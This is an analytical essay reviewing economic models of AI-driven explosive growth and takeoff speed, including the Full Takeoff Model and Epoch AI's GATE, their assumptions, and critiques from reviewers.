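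The outcome depends on how difficulty is distributed across tasks. If difficulty has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this steady-growth case, output and wages rose at about the pace rich countries have seen for a century. But the human brain has finite computing power, so the tasks people can do may have a maximum difficulty. In that case, machines can do all of them by a definite date. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation after 20 years and after 5, the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Growth became about ten times as fast as in the steady case, especially in the five-year version, and wages collapsed.

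Automation can also outpace the supply of capital. In the economy with ten units of capital per worker, automating more than 91% of tasks adds nothing to output until more capital is built. At that share, each automated task has no more capital than each human task has labour, so spreading the capital over more tasks gains nothing. With σ at 0.2, wages in this example rise until machines do about 80% of the tasks, then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over much of the work but leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse there too, but recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

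### Automating production alone, or research alone

Machines might take over production well before research, or the reverse. Trammell and Korinek analysed both cases and found a much stronger case for faster growth when production is automated. Once capital substitutes for labour closely enough that people are no longer a bottleneck, growth rises sharply under almost any standard assumptions, unless people save very little or machines take a very long time to produce their own replacements.

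Natural resources would slow this down. Investment doesn't create more land or minerals, but their owners receive less than 5% of income. If the other 95% went to capital, and σ between resources and everything else were one, long-run growth would be 20 times the growth rate of technology by Zeira's formula. With capital's share at a third, as it is now, the multiple is 1.5. With σ below one, resources could eventually bring growth down to the pace at which people learn to use them better. Trammell and Korinek think that is a long way off, and note that humanity uses less than a five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight.

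The effects of automating research alone are less certain. Bloom's estimate implies an r of about a third for the economy as a whole, far below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. Technological growth would then still depend on population growth in the long run, and automating research would only raise technology's growth rate from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

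Growth could be much faster before that limit took hold. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. Research on that scale might well produce the machines that automate production, and if both production and research are fully automated, growth in the standard equations is singular however low r is.

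### Four sectors that feed one another

The average r also hides large differences between industries. Chip density has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce behind it, which implies an r of about 5 for hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the economy into four sectors: production, software research, hardware research, and research that raises productivity in general. AI does part of the human work in each sector. The AI workforce grows in proportion to effective compute, and higher output pays for more chips.

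The condition for explosive growth comes from following one trip round these loops. Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1%, and let f_Y, f_S, f_H and f_A be the shares of human tasks that AI has taken over in production, software research, hardware research and general research. Tasks combine with σ at one, as in Zeira's model. The extra AI workers then have these effects:

- Software improves by f_S/β_S percent, so each chip runs more AI workers.
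- Chips improve by f_H/β_H percent.
- Output rises by f_Y percent, including what comes from the extra capital it pays for, and spending on chips rises with it.
- General productivity improves by f_A/β_A percent. Once capital has adjusted, this raises output and chip spending by f_A/[(1−α)β_A] percent, where α is capital's share of income.

If these gains together enlarge the AI workforce by more than the original 1%, each round is bigger than the last. Growth is therefore explosive when

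f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/[(1−α)β_A] > 1

Here λ is one, so 1/β is each sector's r. Put β at 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, and capital's share at 0.4. One point of automation then counts 1 in production, 1 in software research, 5 in hardware research and 0.54 in general research. If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, that share is multiplied by 7.54, and growth explodes once it passes 13%. The other thresholds follow in the same way:

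| Where AI takes over tasks | Share needed |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |

Growth would speed up well before these thresholds. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article about the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Growth rises disproportionately with automation because the feedback loops compound. If each round adds half as much as the one before, the total is twice the original gain, and if each adds nine tenths as much, the total is ten times the original gain. But an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach its singularity, since each round would be only slightly larger than the one before.

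In the model's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, the pace of AI progress is set to match recent trends, and the singularity comes within six years. At a β_S of 1, automating software research alone brings the sum to exactly one, the border between steady and explosive growth. Automating 5% of tasks in the other sectors adds 0.33, three quarters of it through hardware. Davidson and colleagues call this an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation and say it leaves out bottlenecks.

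### What the thresholds rest on

The 13% threshold is most sensitive to the value of r for hardware. It would be 20% if that r were 2.5 instead of 5, and 28% if it were 1. Trammell and Korinek note that the estimate of 5 relies on the assumption that chip research gained nothing from advances in other industries. If optics, chemistry and materials science contributed to past hardware progress, chip researchers achieved less on their own than the estimate implies.

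Software hardly affects the 13% figure but could determine the six-year result. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the model, estimates r for software at 0.825 from a chess program and about 1.3 from other software. With 5% automation elsewhere, the sum exceeds one if r for software is above about 0.67. Both estimates are above that threshold, but the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range, 0.5, is below it.

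Growth depends more on σ than on either of these. At σ = 1, a large enough AI workforce can make up for any shortage of human work, so automating a small share of tasks can drive growth in the whole economy. At σ = 0.5, automating 13% of production tasks and then stopping would raise output by at most 32% at any given level of technology, however many AI workers there were. The same ceiling would apply to research effort. As the number of AI workers grows, each additional one contributes less, an effect that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti examine in their work on weak links. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset them.

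By the ceiling formula, at σ = 0.5 output can grow in the long run about twice as fast as the remaining human tasks disappear, so growth of 20% a year requires machines to take over about 10% of those tasks each year. For growth to keep accelerating, that percentage has to keep rising, and for output to become infinite by some date, machines must have taken over the last human task by then. If task difficulty has a Pareto tail, as in Korinek and Suh's steady case, AI improvement at a constant exponential rate is not enough for either. AI would have to improve faster than exponentially, which is why the software loop matters for the economy even if software research is a tiny part of it.

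The research channel looks much weaker in another 2026 model, where σ is 0.5 from the start. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Nearly all of the gain comes from production. Faster research adds less than 1% to output per worker, because physical tasks hold it back and new ideas take more than four years to build up. The model cannot produce a singularity because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, and Korinek and colleagues consider their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. Korinek also co-wrote the paper with the 13% threshold.

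## A compute-based simulation: the Full Takeoff Model

Growth theory gives the share of tasks that machines must take over before growth explodes, but it gives no dates. Getting dates requires tying that share to something people can forecast. Korinek and Suh tied it to the computation a machine needs to perform each task. A year earlier, Tom Davidson had tied it to the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do the task. His simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, calculates how fast effective compute would grow as AI takes over more of the research that increases it. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the experiments, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the website where anyone can change the inputs. A later commenter on Davidson's forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model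 of AGI takeoff".

### What Davidson took from Bio Anchors

The model's starting point was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, usually known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how many computational operations it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, where transformative AI means AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. She drew on trends in machine learning and on comparisons with biology, such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime or the computation that evolution did. Her probability distribution was very wide, with a median of about 10^35 operations.

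She then projected spending on the largest training run, operations per dollar, and the efficiency of algorithms. Their product is the effective compute of the largest run, and transformative AI arrives when that exceeds the requirement. Her best guess was that each factor would double roughly every two and a half years, so effective compute would grow by about 0.36 OOMs a year, slowing to 0.26 once spending reached 1% of American GDP.

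Davidson raised the requirement to 10^36, because AI that can do every cognitive task is harder to build than AI that transforms the economy. He also replaced the fixed trends with a model in which hardware and software improve in response to research effort, and AI supplies a growing part of that effort.

### From effective compute to tasks

Davidson added a second threshold because a single one gives only an arrival date, not the length of the takeoff. His best guess is that training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms. He calls the distance between the two thresholds, here 4 orders of magnitude, the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The model interpolates between the thresholds. For example, if tasks were spread evenly over the gap, AI could do 40% of them at 10^33 operations, 60% at 10^34 and 80% at 10^35.

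Each level of ability also has a runtime requirement, because AI automates a task only when there are enough copies to replace everyone who does it. Davidson assumes that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10^16 operations a second, again with 2020 algorithms. According to a comment under the same post, training such a system at the default settings takes about 13 orders of magnitude more computation than running it for one human working year. A world with enough chips to train it could therefore run about 10 trillion copies, by Davidson's estimate. In the model, the runtime requirement seldom delays automation unless the training requirement is low.

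Such a surplus might replace some training, since a weaker AI often does better if it can think for longer or choose among many attempts. Davidson thinks this could cut the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, and including it in the model brings full automation about five years sooner. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an assessment of Davidson's draft, calls the case for this trade-off strong enough that the default settings should include it.

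### Crossing a gap of four OOMs

Davidson first calculated how long the crossing would take if people used the new AI only for demonstrations. The speed is the sum of the growth in spending, hardware and software. He puts it at about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, while developers can still raise the share of the world's chips that goes into the largest training run, and 0.4 after that share reaches its limit. At an average of 0.5, a gap of four OOMs takes eight years. A gap of two OOMs would take only two or three years, because the rising share of chips could cover half of it.

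Automation shortens this. Suppose AI matches people at the tasks it takes over, and researchers move at once to the tasks that remain. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and research goes twice as fast. In general, if a fraction x of the tasks remains, research goes 1/x times as fast. Suppose also that all growth in effective compute speeds up by this factor and that tasks are spread evenly over the gap:

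| Tasks AI can do | Years without automation | Years with automation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 40% to 60% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 60% to 80% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 80% to 100% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Whole gap | 8 | 3.2 |

With automation, the crossing is 2.5 times as fast, and the first half takes most of the time. Davidson was surprised to get the same ratio from the full simulation, which contains much more than this sketch. The simulation's crossing times are longer, about 12 years without automation and 5 with it, partly because hardware progress depends on all the research done so far. If annual research spending suddenly starts growing at 17% a year instead of 5%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of even 10% a year.

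### Inside the simulation

At the centre of the model are three production functions, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines human labour, capital and effective compute. The simulation repeats the same steps for each short interval of time:

1. Multiply software efficiency, operations per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
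2. Find the share of tasks that AI can do at that level, and check that there is enough runtime compute to do them.
3. Calculate economic output and the amount of hardware and software research.
4. Update capital, chips, software and spending, and start again.

Population and general productivity follow fixed trends. AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms but not, in this model, the rest of science.

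Davidson's best guess for the elasticity of substitution between tasks is two thirds (he writes it as ρ = −0.5). Scarce human work therefore holds output back, though less than at the 0.5 used in many of the earlier examples. He gives a range for how much automation multiplies output, or research per year:

| Tasks automated | AI only matches people | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2 |
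| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

The low figures come entirely from people moving to the remaining tasks. The high figures are the growth theorists' upper limit, which is 1/(1−f)³ at this elasticity.

Some tasks can be done only by machines and equipment, not by people or AI. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra capital would raise GDP about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. He defended the difference by arguing that billions of copies of the cleverest people, thinking at a hundred times normal speed, could do a great deal for research but much less to provide goods and services with existing technology. In software research, computing power for experiments takes the place of capital.

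The amount of research then feeds into an idea production function for each field. Davidson infers from past data that each doubling of cumulative research yields about five doublings of operations per dollar and 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Both returns fall towards zero as the technology nears its limits. He also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the average job. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it might do 40% of those in AI research, which would make research at least 1.7 times as fast by the formula above.

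### The three-year result

The simulation gives five years when every input takes its best-guess value. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI ran it 10,000 times with random inputs. For most inputs, Davidson had set a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws fell between the conservative and best-guess values and half between the best-guess and aggressive values, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The training requirement came from a slightly adjusted version of Cotra's distribution. Some inputs were correlated, so a high training requirement, for instance, tended to come with a wide gap.

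The program redrew any combinations which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff from five years to about four. Allowing for the chance that AI research is much easier to automate than other work shortened takeoff by roughly another year.

The table gives the years from 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks, assuming that AI gets to 100% before 2100:

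| Percentile | Model | Model with a lower training requirement | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

The middle column uses a median requirement of about 10^31 operations. To reach his own view, Davidson adjusted the model's results by eye. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under a year, in case AI makes a sudden jump, and otherwise lengthened takeoff by about 30% to account for delays the model leaves out. The two changes nearly cancel at the median but widen the range. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports slightly different Monte Carlo results, with a median of 3.6 years, presumably because they come from another version of the inputs.

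Takeoff is slower when measured by AI research alone, with a median of 4.3 years from automating 20% of its tasks to automating 100%. This period starts earlier, before AI has sped up research very much. In the median results, the doubling time of software efficiency falls from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 2.4 years five years before, and to 0.2 years in the last year. The doubling time of world output falls from 21 years to 0.7 years, although Davidson thinks output grows much too fast in the model because there is no delay between developing an AI and using it.

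The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors, which uses nearly the same requirement. With the requirement for full automation fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings that date forward, because AI good enough to help with research arrives sooner. But if full automation is itself easy to reach, it comes early and takeoff is also fast, because less progress is left to make.

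### How wide is the gap?

Davidson considers the gap the most important input after the training requirement, but no experiment has measured it. He illustrates it with the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising flood. The area of each region represents the economic value of its tasks, and its height represents how difficult they are for AI. The gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

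The full *Takeoff speeds report* collects several kinds of evidence, each with a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Gap in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI masters some tasks with far less training than others | about 5 | 4 |
| Progress within one domain as training grows | about 5 | 3 |
| Some tasks need training on much longer stretches of work | over 5 | 2 |
| Brain size and ability across animals | about 3 | 2 |
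| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Jobs are hard to automate in part | smaller | 4 |

The first line rests partly on extrapolations of how OpenAI's GPT language models would score on standard tests. The models were on course to pass 90% on the easiest test 4 or 5 OOMs before they did so on the hardest. Davidson reduced this gap somewhat because training methods were improving, then added 2 OOMs because real jobs vary more than language tests do.

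The estimate from human brains is much more speculative. Studies suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is 24 successive increases of 10%, or about 110 points, which would take someone from an IQ of 45 to 155. If AI models gain as much from size, and training compute rises with the square of size, this takes 2 OOMs of training compute. Davidson himself saw the problem that AI doesn't gain abilities in the order the human IQ scale would suggest. Calculators easily multiply seven-digit numbers, which no one with an IQ of 45 can do in their head.

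The last line could make the gap much narrower. Suppose there are a hundred small tasks, each job consists of ninety of them, and it isn't worth using AI in a job until it can do eighty of the ninety. Hardly any automation would happen until AI could do most of the tasks, and then it would happen in every job at about the same time.

The gap also has upper and lower limits. Davidson doubted that 10^27 operations would be enough for 20% of tasks, so with a requirement of 10^36 the gap can't exceed 9 OOMs. He settled on 4 OOMs and considered anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

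The reviewer rated the treatment of this evidence a serious flaw. The reviewer argued that progress within one domain is irrelevant, because AI had already surpassed the best people in some fields while barely starting on others, and that the brain comparisons give only a minimum, because they ignore differences in how hard a task is for machines and for people. The reviewer also objected to averaging several minimums, since the true value must be at least as high as the largest. Davidson acknowledges in his report that some of his figures are underestimates, but he still used a weighted average to help settle on 4 OOMs. The reviewer seems right on this point, which probably implies a longer takeoff. In the worked example, crossing a gap of 6 OOMs would take 4.8 years, compared with 3.2 years for 4 OOMs.

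### What 20% of tasks means

Weighting tasks by 2020 earnings avoids counting them, since the count would depend on how finely the work was divided. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in manual jobs, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a problem, but not the physical work. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour, so 20% of tasks corresponds to roughly $10 trillion. When Davidson wrote, estimates of the whole AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, which suggested that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

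The year used for the weights matters because automating work lowers its price. Machine translation had a low value by 2020 partly because computers already did it well. The reviewer suggested repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 to see whether the results changed.

A commenter argued that, by the economic weights of the time, the Industrial Revolution may have automated 70% or more of earlier work without any takeoff of this kind. Davidson agreed with the history but did not think it undermined his report. Most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and the machines that replaced them did not bring anyone close to automating everything else. He accepted that AI might likewise do 20% of today's tasks using methods that don't help automate the rest. The gap, as he defines it, would then be very wide, and takeoff would be slow.

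### Can one number rank every task?

The mapping uses effective compute to represent everything that makes AI more capable. As effective compute rises, AI takes over tasks in a fixed order, and a better algorithm lowers the requirement for every task by the same factor. Davidson's own evidence doesn't fit this assumption well. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, was about the same size as the first GPT model but took about 20,000 times as much computation to train. The compute needed for a skill therefore depends heavily on how developers train for it, and a new method could lower the requirement for some tasks but not others, changing their order.

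The size of an algorithmic gain may also depend on scale. The reviewer cited measurements comparing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. They performed equally well at about 3.5 × 10^18 operations, and the transformer's advantage grew steadily with compute beyond that point. If that pattern continued, its advantage would become about 150 times larger between 10^24 and 10^36 operations. Three such advances would make the model's figure for effective compute too low by a factor of several million, and the real crossing would be faster. This extrapolates over 12 OOMs from one comparison, but it agrees with evidence Cunningham and colleagues cite that algorithmic gains are larger in the biggest training runs.

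Some advances may not be equivalent to any amount of compute. The reviewer thought getting models to reason in steps was one such advance, and that one or two more like it might lead to full automation within a few years. The reviewer expected a slower takeoff than Davidson did if Davidson's framework was right, but saw a good chance of a much faster one because the framework might be wrong. Davidson put about a 6% chance on a single jump, somewhere around human ability, worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

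Trent Kannegieter drew the opposite conclusion in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*. He argued that AI would need breakthroughs in abstract reasoning that more compute could not supply, and that good training data might run short as AI-written text filled the internet and copyright suits restricted what developers could use. Later models have made the first argument largely outdated. The second concerns a real omission, since the Full Takeoff Model leaves out training data entirely. Davidson acknowledges this and says takeoff could be slower or faster depending on how quickly developers can get more data.

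### Delays, crowding and money

Davidson accounts for the time it takes to deploy AI mainly through his definitions. The one-year limit in his definition of "readily" excludes early systems that are awkward to use, which narrows the gap. The reviewer objected that narrowing the gap is a poor substitute for a delay because it doesn't rule out singular growth, whereas a minimum delay does, as Ord later proved. Davidson expects delays to be short where they matter most, since AI research and chip manufacturing aren't customer-facing and attract less regulation.

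When a commenter asked whether he had considered unemployment caused by automation, Davidson similarly replied that the model unrealistically moves people to new tasks as soon as AI takes over their old ones. He thought this mattered less in AI research, where AI would probably take over parts of jobs before whole ones.

Kannegieter also thought the model overstated how well research can be divided among many workers. The default λ is 0.7, so doubling research effort makes progress 62% faster. He tried 0.1, where doubling effort adds only 7%, and the model's date for full automation moved from 2040 to 2045. One commenter got a delay of only two or three years with other settings, and questioned whether the penalty for duplicated work should apply at all when AI helps existing researchers work faster, since no one is added to the team. Kannegieter's other arguments were that automation would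 raise GDP less than Davidson assumed, leaving less to invest, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set chip production back by about 20 months.

Another commenter doubted that economists' equations for research have enough evidence behind them to support any forecast. Davidson replied that the equations give the same answer as extending past trends if research effort keeps growing at its past rate. He said they differ only if effort grows faster, in which case extending the trend would be misleading. His reply supports the form of the equations more than the numbers in them. He calls his estimates of future investment and research returns "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

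Davidson conceded most about how the model treats investment. The summary that Open Philanthropy published describes the investment rules as "hacky". In the model, spending speeds up once enough people notice what AI is worth, and companies never consider whether a larger training run would pay for itself. Davidson told a commenter that if AI firms couldn't capture much of the value they created, they might struggle to fund training runs much above $5 billion, and takeoff would be slower. Epoch AI was already working on a model in which investors would weigh the returns.

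## GATE and the modelling of AI investment

In March 2025 Epoch AI released *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Davidson had said was coming. It keeps his assumption that AI takes over tasks in a fixed order as effective compute grows, but replaces his investment rules with a hypothetical decision-maker who weighs the cost of AI spending against all its future returns. On the default settings, this decision-maker devotes about a quarter of world output to AI in 2025, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Epoch AI doesn't expect either to happen, but how a fairly standard economic model produces these results shows how strongly takeoff depends on what investors know and when they act on it.

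### Buying effective compute

The decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, can raise effective compute by paying for more chips, for research on better chips or for research on better software. For software, the idea production function is

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−φ)

S is software efficiency and I is annual spending on software research. θ and φ correspond to δ and β in the earlier version, and hardware has an equation of the same form. Epoch AI sets λ at 0.14, so doubling the research budget makes progress only 10% faster. It got this value by multiplying 0.4, an estimate for the chess program Stockfish, by 0.35, because part of any extra spending goes to higher prices for the same research. Progress also slows as efficiency nears a ceiling, which by default is 10,000 times the 2025 level for software and 100,000 times for hardware.

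The input to research in this equation is money. Unlike in the Full Takeoff Model, AI does not do any of the research itself, and speeds it up only by making the world richer.

Buying chips in a hurry is expensive. Let x be the computing power added in a year, as a fraction of what already exists. The bill, as a multiple of what the existing stock would cost at ordinary prices, is

[(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (a × χ)

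By default a is two years, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory, and χ is 4. Dividing the bill by x gives the price of each new chip:

| Computing power added in a year | Price per chip, relative to the ordinary price |
|---|---|
| 10% of the existing stock | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

For very fast expansion, the cost rises with the fourth power of x, so a hundred times the budget buys only about three times as many chips. Epoch AI took the two-year figure from a study of 635 factory projects. It chose the exponent because it judged chip production harder to scale up than ordinary capital, for which it assumes quadratic costs. The resulting cost curve may be too steep. Trammell and Korinek put the recent doubling time of the stock of Nvidia chips at ten months. In GATE, expansion at that pace would cost more than ten times the ordinary price, far more than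 companies have paid. If costs rose less steeply, the default run would be even faster.

### Turning compute into workers

The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it. Training determines the automated task share, f, which in GATE covers every task in the economy, physical ones included, with equal weights. It starts at 10% and stays there until effective compute C passes a lower threshold C₀. From there it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute until AI can do everything at C₁:

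f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

The upper threshold, taken from Bio Anchors, is 10^36.5 operations, and the lower one is about 10^30.6. The gap of six orders of magnitude is wider than Davidson's four. Cotra's figures were for 2020 algorithms, but GATE counts software efficiency from 2025. Epoch AI mentions no adjustment for progress between those years, so the requirement is probably too high by an order of magnitude or more.

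C also includes a bonus for giving AI more computation at runtime. A hundred times as much computation at runtime can replace ten times as much in training, up to a limit that raises C by 2.5 OOMs. With this bonus, the largest training run has to grow a little over 200-fold from its starting size of 5 × 10^25 operations before AI takes on any new tasks. The planner can reach that size quickly because the world's available AI chips start out at 10^28 operations a year, 200 times the size of the starting run, and the planner, unlike any company, can put all of them into a single run.

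GATE uses the compute left after training to run "digital workers". The number of digital workers on each task is the compute the planner assigns to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. Epoch AI set this requirement at 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks, based on early programs for reading printed characters, and at 10^24 for the hardest, based on the human brain plus a margin. The starting stock of compute could run ten thousand digital workers on the hardest tasks if anyone knew how to train them.

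### A planner who knows what is coming

People and digital workers are interchangeable within any task that AI can do. Let E_i be the number of both on task i. The tasks combine into effective labour E, which produces output Y together with ordinary capital K:

E = (∫ E_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

The default ρ is −0.65, which makes the elasticity of substitution σ about 0.61. Epoch AI derived this value from published elasticity estimates between 0.45 and 0.87. Those estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy, which matches substitution between tasks only if the automated share of tasks stays constant.

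GATE holds general productivity, A, constant. If AI could improve A, output would often become infinite at a finite date, and a planner can't sensibly choose between infinite amounts of consumption. Partly for this reason, GATE leaves out what many growth theorists consider AI's most important effect, its contribution to research in general.

Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of AI research. The aim is to make the following total as large as possible, where c is consumption per person and n is population growth:

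∫ e^(−(0.05 − n)t) × [c^(1−η) − 1] / (1 − η) dt

The first factor discounts the future at 5% a year. The second makes extra consumption worth less to richer people. With η at 1.45, a dollar is worth 2.7 times as much to someone half as rich. If people will be twice as rich in ten years, a dollar invested today must return at least $4.50 by then to be worth giving up. Although the planner isn't especially patient, it invests heavily because the returns in the model are enormous and it knows in advance exactly how much compute every task will require.

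No formula gives the best investment plan in GATE, so a computer starts with a trial plan covering 160 simulated years and improves it step by step. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that this search sometimes fails for unusual settings.

### The default run

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The launch announcement for *GATE* gave a figure of nearly $20 trillion. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would do much of their work after full automation. If reaching full automation a year sooner is worth about $50 trillion, then reaching it six months sooner would justify spending $25 trillion. The planner makes much of this investment before AI is doing anything useful, moving resources out of ordinary capital and into chip factories and data centres in anticipation.

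In GATE, economic growth passes 20% a year when AI can do only about 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, when AI can do 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected the remaining human work to hold back output for longer.

A rough calculation shows why it doesn't. Suppose digital workers are so plentiful that automated tasks are never scarce, and people move at once to the tasks that remain. Going from 20% to 40% of tasks then raises output 1.6-fold, even with no additional ordinary capital. The annual growth rate depends on how long this takes:

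| Time from 20% to 40% of tasks | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 17% | 8% |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 1.1% |

The right-hand column uses the strongest bottleneck in Epoch AI's range, which halves growth. The slower progress through the tasks cuts growth to a seventh. The 23% is therefore mostly a result of how fast the planner gets through the tasks, which depends on how much it spends.

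### Add-ons that slow it down

Epoch AI considered the default results far too aggressive and built three optional features to moderate them. An "R&D wedge" lowers the planner's perceived return on research, because real companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. A second feature makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The third stops people from changing jobs, so workers whose task AI takes over never work again.

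Potlogea and Ho turned on all three, with a wedge of 10 and a planner who assigns a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. When AI could do 40% of tasks, the world economy still grew 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth became explosive around full automation. The wedge alone barely changed investment in 2025, but adding uncertainty reduced it from 24% of world output to about 15%.

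These features are weaker than they sound. The planner may fear that automation will stop at 30%, but in the simulation it never does, because the true limit is always the highest one the planner considers possible. Once automation passes 30%, the doubt disappears and spending recovers. Stopping people from changing jobs has a larger effect, lowering growth from 17% to 10% in the three-year example. None of the add-ons changes the assumption that a digital worker can do physical work without a robot.

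### What Epoch AI claims for the numbers

Potlogea and Ho call 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. According to the documentation, GATE's outputs depend on its assumptions, are not Epoch AI's own forecasts, and are more useful for general patterns than for quantities. The documentation also describes the results as likely to be poor near and after full automation. By then the planner has stopped training AI, because the model includes only tasks that people do today.

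One of Epoch AI's two qualitative claims is that large accelerations in growth happen more easily than its researchers had thought, so confidence on either side is a mistake. Potlogea and Ho give the example of estimating the probability that growth above 30% a year will be possible this century. They consider an estimate below 1% too sceptical and one above 99% too confident. Few people hold views this extreme, so the claim is easy to accept.

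The other possibility is that the world is investing too little in AI. Potlogea and Ho list reasons why real investors might spend less than the model's planner, such as fear of regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and conformism, but they say they can't identify the main one. They also say that harms from AI development weigh against spending more. The evidence for underinvestment seems thin to me, because the model's result for its first year is off by a factor of more than sixty.

 

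### Reviews from both sides

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought GATE far too slow. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he said it captured how AI revenue pays for new chip factories better than earlier models did. But he objected to "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. Such AI might build factories much faster or bypass the existing chip industry. When he ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, takeoff was much less aggressive than in his own median forecast. He also pointed out that the model sets aside no compute for research experiments, which he thought used more than training did.

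Potlogea and Ho largely concede the point about software. In GATE, software efficiency can rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000%, so a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense can't occur in the model.

The economist Ben Golub is much more favourable. In the review that Epoch AI published, he recommends the paper for a leading economics journal and singles out its distinction between software, which improves every existing chip, and hardware, which improves only new ones. His main worry is that the model keeps ρ fixed. An AI that starts by doing routine work for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them, and he thinks many of the results might not hold if ρ changed over time or varied across the economy. He also wants the model to include taxes, subsidies and newly created tasks, and he questions whether companies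 do too little AI research, since they also don't bear the risks it creates. The paper's discussion of limitations covers changing complementarity, citing the same work that Golub recommended, and leaves it for later versions.

The harshest assessment came from the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) on their podcast. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, they put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, both before and after reading the GATE paper. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the website allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030. He thought a planning tool should at least allow for a world without a takeoff.

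They also doubted that one elasticity of substitution could describe every pair of tasks. Benzell argued that most pairs may be easy to substitute, but that the few that aren't will hold back the economy. They also criticised the curve linking compute to automation as made up. They called it S-shaped. It is actually a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the criticism still applies.

Benzell's strongest objection was to GATE's use of an optimising planner to determine saving. A year earlier, he had told one of GATE's developers to let users set the saving rate directly. Full automation would move all income from workers to owners of capital, and how much gets reinvested would depend on those owners, government deficits and politics. An optimising planner reduces all this to a preference for present over future consumption. The earlier arithmetic supports his objection, since the default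 growth rate depends heavily on how much the planner spends.

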